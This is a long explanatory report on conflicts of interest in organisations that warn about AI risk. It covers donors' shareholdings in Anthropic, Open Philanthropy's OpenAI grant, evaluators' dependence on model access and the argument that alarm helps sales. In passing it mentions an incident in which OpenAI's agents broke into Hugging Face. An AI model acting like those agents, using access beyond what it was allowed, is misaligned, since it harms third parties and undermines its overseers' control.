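# Conflicts of interest in organisations that warn about AI risk

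## What a conflict of interest is and which organisations are concerned

Since the mid-2000s, a growing number of institutes, charities and campaign groups have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause severe harm, including human extinction. Many of them have ties to the companies that build it. They take money from donors who invested in those companies, rely on the companies for access to the models they test, or have staff with friends, relatives or former colleagues at the companies. Some critics conclude that these organisations exaggerate the danger because donors and companies profit from alarm. Other critics think the ties make the warnings too mild. Defenders answer that a warning should be judged on the evidence for it, regardless of who funded it.

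In this report, a risk organisation is any institute, charity, campaign group or evaluator whose work includes warning about severe harm from advanced AI. An evaluator is an outside body that tests AI models or reviews a company's claims about their safety. Frontier AI companies are those that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### The definition

The idea of a conflict of interest owes much of its present form to medicine, where drug companies pay many of the doctors and researchers who judge their products. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Thompson (1993) distinguished a professional's primary interest, set by the duties of the job, from secondary interests such as money. The US Institute of Medicine built on this work in a 2009 report. Its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts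 of Interest* (National Academies) defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a judgement about the primary one.

For a doctor, the primary interest is the patient's welfare, and for an AI evaluator it is an accurate account of what a model can do and how dangerous it is. Secondary interests include income, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

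On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anybody gives in to it. Whether a person has a conflict also depends on the task. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an orthopaedic surgeon who owns shares in a maker of hip prostheses. The surgeon has a conflict when writing a guideline on hip osteoarthritis but not when reviewing a paper on diabetic foot ulcers.

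It is hard to tell from people's decisions or record whether a conflict of interest influenced them, though people accused of a conflict often ask to be judged that way. The Institute of Medicine's committee gave two reasons. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct motives from a long series of small judgements, and influence can work on people who are unaware of it. The decisions themselves are no easier to judge, because most people who rely on them lack the expertise, and experts may reach a verdict only after the damage is done. A newspaper reader who is told that an unreleased AI model is dangerous, or safe, cannot rerun the test, for example.

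Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee asked how likely undue influence is and how bad the result would be. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent checks it. Discretion matters a good deal for AI, because an evaluator that designs its own test, picks the threshold for concern and writes up the result has far more room for bias than a laboratory following a standard protocol.

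### Six kinds of tie

Several of the following examples come from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay published in 2026 in the newsletter Inside the Black Box.

- Donations: the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for a public statement on extinction risk, got nearly half its operating revenue in 2022–23 from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.
- Company shares: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many risk organisations, was an early investor in Anthropic.
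- Past or hoped-for jobs: Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025.
- Family and friendship: Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and one of its founders.
- Access to models: the evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it model access and large amounts of free use.
- Attachment to one's own theory: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked since 2005 on the danger of superintelligent AI, and would have a lot to give up if that danger proved small.

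One person can have several ties at once, as Karnofsky does. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports no evidence that his job has influenced Open Philanthropy's grants. The definition would lead us to expect this, since the circumstances are on record but their effect, if any, is not. Hoped-for jobs are the hardest tie to document, because there is no record yet of an application that a researcher might make in two years.

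### Whether attachment to a theory counts

It is widely accepted that shares and sponsorship can create conflicts of interest, but people disagree about whether conviction can. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) argued that it should not count as one. To show why, they began with *McTear v Imperial Tobacco* (2005), in which a Scottish judge thought the company's well-paid expert witnesses were less biased than the plaintiff's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to their research.

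Bero and Grundy proposed three rules of thumb for telling a conflict from a mere interest. First, people can in principle get rid of a conflict, for instance by selling shares, whereas researchers cannot get rid of their training. Second, a conflict biases judgement in a consistent direction. Industry sponsorship favours the sponsor, but a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a question. Third, a conflict can have effects far beyond one person, because a sponsor can amplify a single viewpoint across a whole field. Bero and Grundy count personal relationships as conflicts, since people can end or reorganise them and usually help their friends, though the effects seldom spread far.

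They also worried that a rule against strong opinions might in practice remove mainly critics. An analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration examined cases where experts had stepped aside over "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every such case ended in a decision that favoured industry, and no committee had excluded an expert for supporting a drug.

Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, rejected the distinction between financial and non-financial conflicts. They argued that an influence can be strong even if it is hard to measure, and gave the example of religious views about embryos, which held back stem cell research in many countries. Financial and non-financial interests are also hard to separate, since a successful career brings both income and standing. A committee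 member can declare a strong view much as they would declare a shareholding, and the committee can then decide what to do about it.

Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues found no consensus on how to define or manage non-financial interests, and the evidence on their effects consists mostly of a few observational studies that other researchers have rarely replicated. One of their cases is uncomfortable for people who warn about risks, because it shows that someone who was right about one danger can be wrong about the next. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects. He later became convinced that another drug, Debendox, did so too, falsified data to support this claim, and lost his medical licence.

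Bero and Grundy's rules conflict when applied to AI. Under the first rule, belief in the danger is only an interest, because an institute founded to reduce a danger cannot drop that belief and remain the same institute. The other two rules suggest that the belief is a conflict of interest, because the direction of bias is easy to predict in an organisation with a fixed mission, and donors who share the belief can spread it widely by paying for the work. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes how MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote most of the early influential articles on the subject. Researchers and policymakers still use terms the two institutes promoted, such as "alignment" (making an AI system's goals match human values). It seems reasonable to treat a belief as a source of conflict when people are paid to advance it, but not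 when it is only an individual scientist's conviction.

### The usual remedies

Disclosure means telling the audience about an interest so that they can allow for it. Recusal means stepping out of a decision because one has an interest in it. Divestment means giving up the interest, typically by selling shares. Pooled funding means that several donors pay into a common fund whose managers choose the recipients, which weakens the link between any one donor and any one result.

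Disclosure is the easiest of these and probably the weakest. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* describes research in which advisers who had disclosed an interest felt free to give more biased advice because their clients now knew about it. Recusal can be partial. For example, Cochrane reviewers, who write systematic summaries of medical trials, do not judge trials they published themselves, but they can work on the rest of the review.

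These remedies do not work for some of the ties among AI risk organisations. Tallinn could sell shares, but an evaluator cannot do its work without access to models, and a research institute cannot give up its central idea. Where the concern is panel members' convictions, Bero and Grundy preferred adding people with opposing views to removing anyone.

### Types of organisation

| Role | What it does | Examples |
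|---|---|---|
| Research institute | Studies how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it | MIRI, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety |
| Campaign group | Presses governments and the public for limits on AI | Future of Life Institute, PauseAI |
| Evaluator | Tests models or reviews companies' safety claims | METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI |
| Funder | Makes or recommends grants to the others | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy |
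| Company | Trains frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |

The roles overlap. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models and also funds METR. Redwood Research is a research lab, but OpenAI brought it in to help investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR developed an early version of the policies under which developers tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, and many companies have since adopted policies built on that idea. When METR reviews one of those companies, it is partly reviewing its own idea. This gives it an intellectual stake in the review that a financial disclosure would not reveal.

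### Who pays, and what the donors own

Much of the money for this work has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The largest source is the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give that fortune away, and Open Philanthropy began as its giving vehicle, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Good Ventures has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving, and the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

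How much of this went to AI risk is less clear. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety research since 2017 at about $336 million, or 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding. It later gives $336 million as the total for all causes since 2011. The second claim cannot be right if the couple have given away more than $5 billion, and the error is a reason for caution about the first.

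Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it continued to spend millions. The fall may only reflect the timing of a grant, but it shows how much of such an organisation's income can depend on one funder's decision.

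Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale. The stake was worth billions of dollars by the time Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

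This goes some way towards divestment by removing the prospect of private gain, which is what people usually worry about. But a nonprofit with billions in Anthropic shares has more to give away when the price rises, and as long as its name is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it supports organisations that judge Anthropic. Moskovitz's public position would not obviously help raise Anthropic's share price. He told the newspaper that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down".

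The other large donor is Tallinn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder, approached him in early 2021 while looking for investors, and the investment has since made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. It also names him as the main funder of SaferAI, which rates the safety practices of AI companies, including Anthropic. Tallinn backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has directed $150 million to its causes since 2019, by the essay's count. He too has called for restraint, telling the BBC that AI training should pause, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*.

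Accounts differ on whether Tallinn was a member of Anthropic's board or only an observer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes him as an observer. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) lists six directors and one vacant seat as of October 2026. Tallinn is not among the six, so he had no director's vote in the weeks before the company went public. The list does not show what position he held in earlier years.

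Donors' shareholdings can create conflicts of interest even in organisations that refuse company money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier companies, though it uses model access and free usage that AI companies provide. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, several pooled funds, and donors acting on recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some of its budget therefore probably comes from a man whose wealth depends largely on a company METR assesses. The link is indirect and METR publishes it, so the conflict is mild by the Institute of Medicine's criteria. SaferAI has a stronger conflict because the investor is its main funder.

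The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, is less dependent on Coefficient Giving than most organisations in the field. This is because its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

The sources of funding are about to change, because people who work at the companies now have far more money. Anthropic's stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. That is roughly twenty times what Moskovitz and Tuna have given through Good Ventures. The founders announced the pledge in January 2026, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, written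 later that year but before the stock market debut, estimated its value at up to $37.8 billion. Employees will also have money to give, though many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement in a different legal form. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and that stake makes up most of the foundation's assets.

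Nobody knows yet how much of this wealth will go to risk organisations, and nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. But an organisation can have an interest in a donor's fortune before it receives any money. A charity that hopes for a grant from Anthropic's founders already has reason to want the company's shares to do well, and to hesitate before publishing something that would annoy the founders.

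## From research institutes to campaigners and inspectors, 2000 to 2026

Many of the ties between risk organisations and AI companies are older than the companies. In the 2000s and early 2010s, people who hoped to build superhuman AI and people who feared it attended the same conferences, and some belonged to both groups. Theorists later became funders, campaigners, government advisers and inspectors, and often kept their old connections.

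### The Singularity Institute and DeepMind, 2000 to 2014

MIRI began as a project to build the technology it now warns about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was 20 when he called for an institution to bring about the Singularity, the moment when machines become smarter than people and start to improve themselves. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he considered starting an AI industry for this purpose, though within the year he thought this might be unnecessary. In July 2000, he and two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Until 2006, its stated purpose in tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

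"Friendly" meant that the machine would have goals good for people. At first this was a requirement for a system the institute planned to build itself. Some time between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute put more and more of its effort into warning others about the danger. By 2001 it had already begun to "evangelize" Friendly AI to others in the field, as Yudkowsky put it in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

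GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) described the institute's mission as lowering the risks of AI. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, had received several questions about whether the institute was worth a donation. Karnofsky went on to write a critique of the institute, but his later organisation, Open Philanthropy, became one of its main funders, with grants of $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020.

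The institute's first famous donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and Thiel matched $100,000 in donations that winter. From 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, for researchers, futurists and investors. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel sat beside Yudkowsky on a panel at the 2009 summit and said that once he had learned about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world."

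DeepMind's founders met Thiel, their first big investor, through this conference. Shane Legg's thesis on machine intelligence had won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to TEDAI's *Shane Legg*. In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis travelled from London to look for money. According to *Book Review*, a newsletter's account of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history *The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis also spoke there that year, and DeepMind (2019) still listed the talk on its website nine years later.

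Hassabis has said that at an event in Thiel's house, he spent his one minute or so with Thiel talking about chess because everyone else was pitching a company. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) describes the result as DeepMind's first major investment.

Jaan Tallinn reached DeepMind through the same circle. He doubted that AI was dangerous until he talked to Yudkowsky for four hours in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He also met Dario Amodei through MIRI. Tallinn has called it misleading to name him and Thiel as DeepMind's funders, as some accounts do. He did not take part in the first funding round, series A, but his investment fund joined series B and C and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He also sat on DeepMind's board, according to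 Semafor.

By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive for him and too mainstream. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's history, calls the second reason bizarre for 2012. Hassabis disliked fundraising and money was getting tight, and in 2014 the founders sold the company to Google.

By then the Singularity Institute was withdrawing from public outreach. It sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, renamed itself MIRI, and concentrated on the mathematics of safe AI.

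### Funding OpenAI and Anthropic, 2015 to 2022

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, took over much of the publicity. In January 2015, it and MIRI organised a conference in Puerto Rico that *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a landmark. The institute also published an open letter in which many AI experts called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for a worldwide research programme, as *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records. Two years later, a second conference at Asilomar in California produced principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. None of this put much of a burden on AI developers, because the campaigners wanted more safety research and better intentions, and had not yet called on anyone to stop.

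At the end of 2015 Musk also co-founded an AI developer, OpenAI, with Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman. According to Fortune (2023), they set it up as a nonprofit in response to Google's $600 million purchase of DeepMind, because they feared that Google's lead could turn into a monopoly. The first organisation discussed in this section had earlier helped DeepMind find funding.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, much more than it had given any other group working on AI risk. It received no shares in return. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the main purpose was a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other director, and visit about once a week.

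Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to gain influence over OpenAI. It thought that if transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any organisation that only worked on reducing risk, so someone who cared about safety should be close to its decisions. It also thought a leading lab could make safety research look respectable and offer safety researchers careers. OpenAI had first asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal.

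Open Philanthropy disclosed several relationships at the end of its explanation. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most suitable labs "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It did not say which advisers it meant, so readers could not tell whether Amodei and Christiano had helped to choose OpenAI.

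This was a serious conflict of interest by the Institute of Medicine's criteria, because the relationships were close, the sum was large and the funder had wide discretion. The disclosure was also unusually frank. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that a group might answer mainly to its funder if that funder supplied too much of its budget, so it preferred to avoid supplying too large a share. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget but admitted that it was less comfortable with its share of other grantees' budgets in the field.

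Five months later, in August 2017, Open Philanthropy adopted a policy of generally leaving relationships out of its public grant write-ups, and it removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It left up a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important for understanding a grant, and the OpenAI disclosure stayed online. It said the change was meant to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, which is a fair concern because a disclosure like the one about Karnofsky's household exposes people's private lives. But Open Philanthropy was a leading funder in a small field, and since 2017 readers have been unable to tell whether a grant with no disclosure involved personal ties.

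Anthropic grew out of the same group of friends and colleagues. Amodei left OpenAI and started the company with his sister and others, partly because they thought OpenAI did not focus enough on safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Tallinn's co-investors in the first large funding round were Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit, according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). Hassabis, the head of a rival frontier AI company, also invested early and so had an interest in Anthropic's success. His stake stayed private until the Financial Times revealed it in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor*.

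Tallinn had doubts about the investment. He thought it was good to have a company focused on safety, but he called it "proliferation" because another competitor might speed up the others. He told Semafor that he wanted someone he trusted on Anthropic's board instead of himself, and he proposed Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before moving to Open Philanthropy. This fits accounts that Tallinn was only a board observer.

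Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, was one of the few people in this history to avoid a conflict of interest before it arose. He declined a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and worried that owning shares would bias his thinking and speech in its favour.

### Open letters and government posts, 2023 and 2024

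The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave risk organisations a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed, but Anthropic and the other labs that Tallinn had funded did not. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

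Tallinn had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, and had funded AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care" about safety. He was now disappointed and said that "Plan A failed", because people at the labs were worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public. He still considered Anthropic the most careful lab, but was unsure whether anyone should be doing what it did.

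Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei had not signed the letter but all signed the statement, most likely because a pause would have hurt their companies, whereas the statement committed them to nothing in particular. That July, Amodei testified about the dangers of AI to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two professors who had signed the pause letter.

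Governments also needed staff who understood the new models. In 2023 the UK set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which helped to prepare that November's AI Safety Summit. The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit, looked into the backgrounds of the taskforce's members and set out its complaints in a brief and in *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, published in Byline Times.

| Member | Role | Ties that The Citizens criticised |
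|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Adviser | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; advised Open Philanthropy when it funded OpenAI; Karnofsky advised his Alignment Research Center |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | DeepMind's founders invested in his company, Entrepreneur First |
| Yoshua Bengio | Adviser | Google gave his institute, Mila, $10 million in three grants from 2016 |
| David Krueger | Researcher | Received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism |

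The complaint about Christiano is the most serious, because the taskforce was going to test models from OpenAI, his former employer, and partner with the Alignment Research Center, which he had founded. The government did not answer when The Citizens asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The complaint about Bengio is weaker, because Google's money went to a large research institute and he had just signed a letter calling for a pause that Google did not support. Krueger's grants came from organisations that worry about AI risk, and such grants usually pay for research rather than adding to a scientist's income. The grants would be more of a concern if he had to judge whether those organisations were right.

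The Citizens argued that company ties and effective altruism both pushed the government to focus on distant catastrophes rather than present harms such as biased algorithms and disinformation. Neither the brief nor the article identifies a decision that a tie changed. Their criticism of procedure is stronger. The government said that its usual conflict of interest policy covered all appointments, and that the chair, Ian Hogarth, was responsible for dealing with his own conflicts. When the reporters asked what this meant in practice for the other appointees, the department did not reply.

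The taskforce later became what is now the AI Security Institute. In April 2024 the US government made Christiano head of AI safety at its own new institute. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team had meanwhile become a separate organisation, METR. Christiano's career therefore connects OpenAI, the advisers to its largest philanthropic funder (formerly a critic), two governments and a leading evaluator.

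Sociologists have an explanation for why the same names keep coming up. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who observed the field's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They found a close-knit community that had its own jargon, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had a large influence on policy for its size. They also saw a risk that its members would all come to think alike. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which is far more hostile to the field, stresses that it grew up mainly outside universities and that its funding networks overlap. A government that hires from such a community by reputation will tend to hire people who already know each other.

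### Books, creators and evaluators, 2025 and 2026

MIRI, which had decided in 2018 to keep its research private by default, changed direction again in 2023. It turned to policy and public communication, and began to advocate an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience, advertised on billboards beside a San Francisco highway.

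Michael Vassar, the institute's president from 2009 to 2012, has said that the thinking behind the book came from his and Yudkowsky's finding that taxi drivers and shop workers responded more sensibly to the argument than educated people did. In October 2025 he told the journalist Cade Metz that the market for apocalyptic warnings had grown faster than the record of correct predictions behind them.

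The New Statesman (2025) dismissed Yudkowsky as "not a serious person" and brought up Thiel's early funding of his institute, MIRI. The money Thiel gave in 2006 is poor evidence of lasting influence, because Thiel has since said that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist", while MIRI wants to ban the most advanced AI altogether. As a bestselling author, Yudkowsky now has other interests, such as income and fame, that he did not have when he wrote for mailing lists.

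Risk organisations also began to pay people who make videos and other online content. The Future of Life Institute funds creators through its Digital Media Accelerator, and other groups offer creators paid fellowships. Viewers may trust a presenter they have watched for years more than an institute they have never heard of, which makes the funding effective. It also makes disclosure more important, because viewers cannot otherwise know that a campaign group helped to pay for the video. Similar funding supports journalists and fellows in Congress.

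Evaluators also began to work more closely with the companies over the same period. Redwood Research helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and in 2026 some companies let in embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Evaluators that once had to guess from outside what a lab was doing could now read some of its internal records, but only as long as the lab allowed it.

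### Whether the people who warned helped to start the race

*EP 4*, a podcast episode about the origins of OpenAI, says that those who "warned most loudly" about superintelligence "became the ones racing to build it first". Its examples are Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, who each feared that someone less careful would build it before they did. A similar charge applies to the institutes and donors who helped such people find money and staff. Whether that charge is fair depends on what would have happened without each tie.

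The DeepMind connection probably mattered most, even though Yudkowsky put no money into the company. In 2010 very few investors would fund research on human-level AI, and Thiel liked the idea partly because it was unfashionable. Without the summit, Hassabis and Legg might have needed much longer to find a backer. But Hassabis might well have met Thiel without the personal introduction, since he was already speaking at the conference and had spent months planning what to say to him. Tallinn bought his share of about 1 percent in later rounds, so it cannot have decided whether DeepMind existed, though it may have helped the company stay independent for longer.

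Some people in the field think the result was lucky. They had expected human-level AI to come from finance or large technology companies with no interest in safety, and they see DeepMind and OpenAI as better leaders than those would have been. This view is hard to test. It also depends on how much the two labs' concern about safety affects how they act under competition, and Tallinn, who knew both labs well, had become pessimistic about that by 2023.

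The dispute over the 2017 OpenAI grant is more detailed. After reviewing messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, a person close to Open Philanthropy put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". This is surely right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old. The person thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and would have created its for-profit company and raised new funds before 2019. The other original donors might also have given more. If the for-profit company would have come earlier, the grant kept OpenAI purely a nonprofit for longer.

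A critic replied that the relevant question was whether OpenAI would have had results good enough to win Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 before its money ran out, rather than whether it would have existed. The critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1 percent chance of producing an impressive model, the chance of at least one success in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

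The value of an extra 30 draws depends on how many OpenAI could already afford. With no other money, $30 million would give it a 26 percent chance of success. If it already had $100 million, the grant would raise its chance from 63 to 73 percent, and if it already had $1 billion, the grant would make almost no difference. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI later said it received about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit. The middle case, in which the grant has a modest but real effect, is therefore closest to the facts.

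The person close to Open Philanthropy rejected the comparison. As a board member of another AI lab, this person had seen investors put in money because they liked the story and some smaller results along the way, and argued that OpenAI would not have needed one spectacular success to raise another $30 million. That seems plausible for a lab with famous founders, and it lowers the estimated effect further. But the people who know most about the grant also have an interest in its having done no harm.

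Opinions also differ on what the board seat achieved. Defenders say it led OpenAI to put more emphasis on alignment research. The person who reviewed the messages said only that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but that OpenAI had also set some good precedents and that much of the point of the grant was to take part in its early decisions. Board seats later proved insufficient to control the company against the wishes of investors and staff. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the board dismissed Altman, but investors and staff sided with him. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

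The grant may have had a larger effect through the people who followed it than through the money itself. Effective altruists took it as a sign that OpenAI was a respectable place to work, and many took jobs there. One defender of the grant, who called it quite likely Open Philanthropy's best, guessed that people with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. The defender thought the money had a tiny effect by comparison, but also that most of these people would have worked at OpenAI without the grant. Others in the discussion thought the estimate was too high.

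With Anthropic, the question is again whether other people would have provided the money. Tallinn argues that they would, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising it. He says that without him and Moskovitz the company would have taken venture capital from the start, perhaps on better terms. He thinks the founders wanted to keep venture investors' profit motive out of their early strategy, and that having investors who shared their concerns may have helped them recruit. One critic of the investment first replied that Anthropic would have struggled without this support, but later accepted that it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere.

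Tallinn accepts as fair the criticism that, even if a single investment changes little, a general policy of investing in AI companies among people worried about AI could change a lot. He replies that he can give away more when his investments do well, and that the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he has made about half of his gifts outside the fund. But he could not easily sell his shares, so much of the money would arrive too late if dangerous AI came very soon.

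## The view that donors and companies gain from alarm

Other critics object to the arrangement Tallinn defends because it gives warnings about AI more funding as AI companies become more valuable. They make two arguments, which people often conflate but which need different evidence. The sales argument is that fear of AI makes the companies' products look powerful and encourages rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The network argument is that a few donors fund the research, advocacy and journalism, making one opinion look like many.

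### The sales argument

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction. He said they did so because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", meaning models that anyone can download and modify, and he called the fear "a weapon for lobbyists". The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, which means bending rules or regulators to serve the firms they should restrain. LeCun thought the real catastrophe would be a world in which a few companies controlled AI.

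Many compliance costs are about the same for a small firm as for a large one. A licence that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million. A group that gives its model away may have no revenue, and because it cannot control what people do with the model afterwards, it could not follow some safety rules however much it spent. Ng and LeCun could also point to Altman's request to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models.

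Both men had interests of their own, since Meta was giving its models away and Ng ran a fund that starts AI companies. Neither their interests nor Altman's determine whether the danger is real.

The marketing half of the argument is more popular on the left. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) sets the companies' warnings beside their fundraising. Jack Clark of Anthropic had just predicted that by the end of 2028 an AI system would probably be able to build a better version of itself without help. OpenAI had let current and former employees sell up to $30 million of shares each, and more than 600 of them made a total of $6.6 billion. The Pulitzer Center, a charity that funds journalism, likewise accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" in its announcement *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the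 New AI Accountability Fellows*.

A warning about an AI system could also help to sell it. Investors who hear that a system might soon improve itself learn that it might also be extremely profitable, and employers who hear that it will destroy office jobs learn that it can do office work. But these critics have documented only the warnings and the money, and they infer that one helped to produce the other. The timing is weak evidence for this, because the companies raise money so often that almost any warning will fall near a funding round. In 2025 the hosts of the podcast All-In said that Anthropic's warnings coincided with its fundraising, but Anthropic had just closed a round and would have had less reason to start pitching to investors.

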